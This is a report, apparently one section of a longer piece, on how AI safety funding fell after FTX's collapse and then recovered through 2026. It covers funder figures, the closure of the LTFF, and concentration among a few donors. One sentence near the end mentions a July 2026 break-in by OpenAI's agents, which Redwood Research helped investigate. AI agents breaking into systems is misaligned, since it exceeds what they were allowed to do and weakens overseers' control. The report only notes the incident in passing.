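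FTX was also only partly responsible for this gap. EA Funds thought its donors were giving less mainly because other longtermist organisations now needed their help, but also because technology shares and cryptocurrencies had fallen. Open Philanthropy, which had provided at least 40% of the LTFF's money in 2022, had replaced its guaranteed grants with the temporary matching scheme. The two organisations wanted more distance from each other, in Open Philanthropy's case partly because of risks to its reputation.

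Cotra and Wentworth could both be right, because they were describing different funders. Open Philanthropy had too few people to spend its money, while the LTFF had too little money for the grants its people wanted to approve. The funders also served different applicants. A commenter on Wentworth's post calculated that in 2022 Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants averaging about $1.3 million, while the LTFF made 135 averaging $38,000. A well-known organisation might get a million dollars more easily than an unknown researcher could get $10,000, because the two applications take similar effort to process and the organisation is easier to trust.

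Of the 262 grants in the FTX Future Fund's accounts for June 2022, 119 were for less than $50,000, and these small grants cost about $2 million in total. Replacing them would have required many separate decisions, though very little money by Open Philanthropy's standards.

Another commenter doubted that a staff shortage was limiting Open Philanthropy's grants, since a funder with money to spare has no reason to raise its bar. But Open Philanthropy had set its bar so that its money would last for decades, and it estimated that it could roughly double its spending before it would be on course to run out of money within about 20 years. Money therefore limited what it was willing to fund in the long run, while staff limited how much of that it could find and approve in 2023. Its staff later agreed that there had been too few of them, but when they looked for the technical safety grants they had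 missed, they found surprisingly few excellent ones that were ready to fund, which fits poorly with both explanations.

In July 2023, McAleese projected that the major EA funders would give AI safety about 30% less that year than in 2022, which supported the view that money was getting scarcer. Removing the Future Fund alone from his 2022 figures gives a fall of 27%. Skoglund and Glade thought the projection too pessimistic because it assumed that Open Philanthropy would give only $50 million. They had counted about $36 million in its public grants from January to July, which suggested roughly $60 million for the year, excluding its spending on bringing people into the field. If the 30% applies to the four funders' combined $117 million, an extra $10 million from Open Philanthropy would reduce the fall to about 21%. Skoglund and Glade still thought a fall was likely.

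The argument over staff continued after the immediate crisis in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a forum discussion from after Open Philanthropy had become Coefficient Giving. One participant could not see how the Survival and Flourishing Fund could be doing useful work while Coefficient Giving was begging for more grantmakers and good organisations still lacked money.

### Putting the estimates on one scale

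The figures differ in large part because they measure different things. The table converts them to yearly amounts for AI safety alone. The conversion treats "several hundred million" as $300 million to $500 million and assumes that the Future Fund would have kept giving 15% of its money to AI, as it had by June 2022. For the LTFF, it uses a share of one half, which is McAleese's estimate for 2022.

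| Measure | Causes counted | As stated | AI safety part, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future Fund commitments, February to August 2022 | AI safety | $32M in total | About $77M at the same pace |
| Expected giving (Skoglund and Glade) | All longtermist causes | Several hundred million a year | $45M–$75M |
| LTFF gap, September 2023 | All longtermist causes | $450,000 a month | About $2.7M |

The two estimates are close, although they first appeared to differ tenfold. They don't independently confirm each other, because both assume the fund would have kept giving at its spring and summer 2022 pace in later years. AI safety's assumed 15% share of the funding is also uncertain. If that share had risen to 20%, the expected loss would be $60 million to $100 million a year. Even at 15%, AI safety would have received $150 million if the fund had reached its $1 billion ceiling.

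The remaining disagreement is about the baseline. Counting only the promises that the fund broke gives a single loss of roughly $16 million, before repayments. If the baseline is instead what the field had reason to expect in the summer of 2022, the loss is about $16 million every few months, for as long as one assumes Bankman-Fried would have kept giving. The first figure is better for deciding what FTX owed its grantees, but the second is more useful for understanding 2023, when people who had planned around the larger sum were looking for work or applying to the LTFF.

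The Long-Term Future Fund's gap is far smaller because it counts only what that fund still lacked after other donors had stepped in, and only for grants that met its raised funding bar. FTX's collapse accounts for all of the broken grant commitments, but only part of that gap and part of the rise in Open Philanthropy's bar. Neither funder published enough to separate the effect of the collapse from the effects of the stock market and a growing field.

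## How AI safety funding recovered, and for whom

Some grantees needed new money within weeks. In November 2022 Open Philanthropy invited applications from people and organisations affected by the collapse whose work fell within its longtermist programmes. They could apply if the Future Fund had never paid them in full, or if they had the money but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors. The form was short, and according to one applicant, the instructions were to attach the old Future Fund proposal and write nothing new.

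Open Philanthropy judged applications from Future Fund grantees by the same standard as its other longtermist grants, which it was raising at the time, and warned that it might turn down a sizeable fraction. It also planned to give some weight to stability and continuity. When a commenter asked whether it would cover grantees' clawbacks, which might cost less than replacing their grants, a staff member said it didn't expect to. Another commenter pointed out that covering clawbacks could attract lawsuits, because suing a grantee is more worthwhile when a rich backer will pay.

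Open Philanthropy later reported that its support for individuals' career transitions totalled $753,162. That is about 5% of the roughly $16 million in AI safety grants that the Future Fund had probably promised but not paid. Open Philanthropy also helped organisations, but those grants are mixed in with its ordinary awards, so the total cost of the effort is unknown.

One possible case is the Center for AI Safety, which had received at least $6.5 million from FTX in 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records a grant of $5.16 million that November. The timing and size suggest a rescue, but Open Philanthropy described the grant only as general support and may have planned it before the collapse. It gave the centre another $4 million in 2023 and, that October, an "exit grant" of $1.9 million, which a funder makes when it is about to end its support.

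Among other donors, the clearest increase came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It gave AI safety about $7 million in all of 2022 and about $13 million in its first round of 2023, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. One recipient was Ought, which had received one of the Future Fund's largest regrants. It is unclear how much of the rest went to people who had lost FTX money.

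### The fall in 2023

McAleese later updated his figures, so his projection that funding would fall by 30% in 2023 can be checked. The table uses his definition of AI safety, which covers work on reducing risks from advanced AI but not subjects such as fairness and privacy.

| Funder | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $73M | $46M | $64M |
| Future Fund | $32M | None | None |
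| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $7M | $30M | $13M |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $5M | $4M | $4M |
| Total | $117M | $80M | $81M |

The total fell by 31%, so the projection was almost exactly right. Open Philanthropy gave less than the $50 million McAleese had assumed, and well below the $60 million implied by Skoglund and Glade's count. SFF gave $23 million more than the year before, which nearly made up for the $27 million drop at Open Philanthropy. That left a shortfall of $37 million, not much larger than the Future Fund's $32 million. But if only half of the Future Fund's commitments reached grantees, the money they received fell by closer to 20%.

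Open Philanthropy had less to give than outsiders realised. Berger (2023) reported in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that its available assets lost almost half their value during 2022. It still expected to recommend over $700 million across all causes in 2023, up from more than $650 million, so a shortage of money can't fully explain why AI safety got less.

Some of the drop may also come from how funders date their grants. A database usually assigns a whole grant to the year of the award, even if the recipient spends it over several years. For example, Open Philanthropy awarded $11 million in 2021 to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, to cover five years. The database shows the full amount in 2021 and nothing afterwards, although the group had about $2.2 million a year to spend.

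The November 2022 grant to the Center for AI Safety had a similar effect, since the centre can't have spent much of it before January. Counting it in 2023 reduces the fall in the four funders' total from 31% to 24%. Single years are therefore a poor guide, but 2023 and 2024 were both about $36 million below 2022, and redating a few grants would not close a two-year gap.

McAleese also counted other sources in 2024, including $10 million from the US National Science Foundation, $9.9 million in research grants from OpenAI and about $5 million from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. These brought the year's total to $111 million, still less than the four main funders alone had given in 2022. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025) found a smaller fall in the broader category of longtermist giving, which was still 13% lower in 2024 than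 in 2022.

### Growth in 2025 and 2026

Funding then grew quickly, mostly because of Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The organisation expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

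These figures are not directly comparable with those in the first table. Coefficient's $168 million for 2024 is more than two and a half times McAleese's $64 million for the same funder and year, because it covers more kinds of work and probably more grants. If McAleese's narrower category stayed at 38% of Coefficient's total, it would have been roughly $133 million in 2025, and Coefficient alone would have passed the 2022 total for all four funders. Unless nearly all the growth was in work that McAleese would exclude, the field's funding probably passed its 2022 level in 2025 and is far above it in 2026.

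The next table gives figures for the larger funders, mainly from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) by Manifund, a platform for funding projects in public. Many of the bulletin's numbers are best guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351M | Over $1B | Its forecast of commitments |
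| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250M | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | A target no longer on its website |
| Macroscopic | $30M | Up to $100M | Its plan for all causes |
| Astralis Foundation | Not published | $100M | Its plan |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Recommended grants, all causes |
| Lightcone Commons | Not yet open | $45M | Expected size of its first round |

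Most of the 2026 column consists of promises and forecasts. By mid-October, Coefficient's public lists showed about $287 million of AI and related grants for the year, less than it said it had committed in August. The lists lag behind its decisions and omitted some of its largest awards, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and more than $70 million for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. The Redwood money covers two years, and a $68 million grant to the research group Epoch AI covers three, so grantees will spend far less than $1 billion in 2026.

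The OpenAI Foundation's figure is even less certain. In June 2026 the foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which includes biological and cyber security as well as model safety. By November, it had not published a list of recipients.

Coefficient expanded mainly because transformative AI might arrive within a few years and a wave of new philanthropy might follow. It wanted organisations to start hiring early so that they could use the later money well. It did not describe the expansion as a replacement for FTX's money. In September 2026 it launched *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders of new AI safety organisations, with grants from $200,000 to more than $200 million. A grant at the top of that range would exceed the Future Fund's total commitments to all causes by June 2022.

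Existing groups have grown too. Open Philanthropy gave the safety research nonprofit FAR.AI $460,000 in July 2023. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced commitments of more than $30 million in 2025 from backers including Coefficient, SFF and Schmidt Sciences.

Government money is modest by comparison. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has more than £27 million for research grants, but some of that comes from philanthropists and from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation are offering universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work on AI interpretability, control and related subjects.

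Companies also fund their own safety research, and some estimates of total funding include it. McAleese estimated that four companies' safety teams cost about $32 million a year around 2023, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. He multiplied the estimated number of safety staff by typical salaries and doubled the result to cover other expenses. The figure is now old, and it is of little use for judging what happened to the Future Fund's grantees, because independent researchers cannot apply for this money.

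### Who was left out

In December 2024 Benjamin Todd, who had just helped SFF choose its grants, argued that the shortage was much worse for some groups than for others. He estimated that more than half of philanthropic AI safety funding came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, which he said had stopped supporting several kinds of work. Some think tanks outside the United States were also reluctant to take its money because they did not want to appear influenced by an American organisation, and as a foundation it could not pay for political campaigns.

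Todd guessed that the affected groups could reach only about a quarter of the available money and faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than other groups. SFF had planned to give $5 million to $15 million in that round and allocated more than $19 million, but this did not fill the gaps. Todd's list of groups that could use more funding included the Center for AI Safety, which no longer received money from Open Philanthropy, and Lightcone Infrastructure. One reader replied that the post had persuaded them to sell an extra $200,000 of OpenAI shares to donate quickly.

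A year later, Lightcone Infrastructure was appealing for donations even as Coefficient was doubling its spending. Lightcone needed about $2 million to keep working through 2026 and expected to shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million. It said that many of its past institutional funders had stopped or reduced their support because of "political or institutional constraints on their giving" rather than doubts about its value. Lightcone had an obvious incentive to say this, but Todd, who did not, had made much the same point about the field as a whole.

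SFF's difficulties in 2026 also suggest that such constraints exist. Its managers admitted that they had passed over some applications their own evaluators wanted to fund, because they did not want to support work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. In October, SFF withdrew one researcher's grant because of public statements it found objectionable. These decisions may have been sensible, but more total funding does not help applicants rejected for such reasons.

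Lightcone survived, and in July 2026 Habryka announced Lightcone Commons, which advises donors on grants. It expected to direct about $45 million in its first round. Moskovitz was among the first donors.

The LTFF, one of the main sources of money for unknown researchers, made only 20 grants in 2025, worth $1.2 million in total. It had made between 100 and 200 a year through 2024, typically of $10,000 to $150,000. The LTFF's grantmaking shrank even though funding for the field as a whole was growing, with Coefficient's commitments more than doubling in 2025. EA Funds closed the LTFF in August 2026 and opened a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, with about $0.9 million of the LTFF's money. The outgoing managers blamed the closure partly on institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy-related projects.

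Other funders have since moved into this part of the field. By November 2026, BlueDot Impact, which began by running AI safety courses, had made nearly 1,200 "rapid grants" averaging about $3,000. It took five days on average to decide on them. It had also made 95 grants, averaging about $59,000, to people changing careers. A student who would have asked a Future Fund regrantor for money in 2022 could apply to BlueDot in 2026, but for much of the time between there was no obvious equivalent.

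Regranting has also returned on a smaller scale. SFF now gives about 40 people budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each for quick grants. The total, about $20 million, is roughly a fifth of what the Future Fund had set aside for its regrantors.

Small grants can still be very hard to win. A programme called grantmaking.ai gave away $1 million in 2026 and funded 33 of 581 applications, or 6%, though many of the rejected applications may have been weak. Coefficient expects to keep rejecting even good proposals so that it can concentrate on its most important bets, and said staff time was the main limit on doing more. Its grants to Resolution, Redwood and Epoch total about $298 million. Large awards like these let a few grantmakers commit a lot of money, and they favour organisations that can absorb it.

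### Dependence on a few donors

In 2022 Open Philanthropy provided 62% of the four main funders' AI safety money, and the Future Fund provided 27%. When the Future Fund closed, the field lost its only other very large donor. Open Philanthropy's share of the remaining funders' giving was 57% in 2023 and 79% in 2024. Its 2024 share drops to 57% if the total includes every source McAleese found.

In Manifund's figures for 2025, which use a broader definition, Coefficient provided 72% of the money from the listed funders. Coefficient's share would fall to about 54% in 2026 if every forecast came true, but without the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million it would be 62%, the same as in 2022. The definitions differ too much for small changes to mean much, but there is no sign of a large fall in dependence on the biggest funder.

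The donors behind these organisations also overlap. Jaan Tallinn was SFF's only funder until Moskovitz joined him in 2026. Moskovitz is paying $29 million of the $63 million recommended in SFF's main round that year. BlueDot received $25.6 million from Coefficient in 2025. A researcher turned down by Coefficient can now apply to more funders than in 2022, but several of them draw on the same fortune.

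Coefficient Giving has become less dependent on Good Ventures. In 2025 it directed more than $200 million from other donors, at least twice as much as the year before. This was about a fifth of its giving across all causes, and it has not published the share for AI safety.

The number of substantial funders has also grown. Five of those in the table hoped to give $100 million or more in 2026, while no AI safety funder gave that much in 2022. If Macroscopic or Astralis closed, the field would lose a much smaller share of its income than it lost with the Future Fund, but losing Coefficient would harm it far more than losing FTX did.

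Much larger sums may come from people who work at AI companies. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the company's November 2026 IPO price, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. If 1% of that went to AI safety, it would be about as much as Coefficient expected to commit in all of 2026. But the founders have not said how they will divide the money between causes, and many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

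Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the same valuation, into a Public Benefit Fund. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the company will keep much of its safety research in-house and intends the fund for other kinds of giving, possibly including help with AI's effects on jobs. Independent safety researchers may therefore receive little of this money.

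Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, thought AI wealth might add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). That figure covers all causes and depends on donors spending a tenth of their new assets each year. Berger said he had "basically no idea" how much of it would go through Coefficient.

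Stan (2026) warned in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this would make independent scrutiny of AI companies depend on their share prices. Redwood, for example, helped investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, and its funder, Coefficient, hopes to attract donors made rich by the AI boom. For now, the argument applies better to the expected money than to Coefficient's existing budget, which comes mostly from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. Some funders are also trying to limit their financial ties to AI companies. Coefficient donates its stakes in them to a malaria charity by default, and Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees.

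These rules deal with conflicts of interest but give little protection against a crash. In 2022 the field's two largest funders ran into financial trouble at the same time. Donors with shares in Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta could easily lose money in the same year too.
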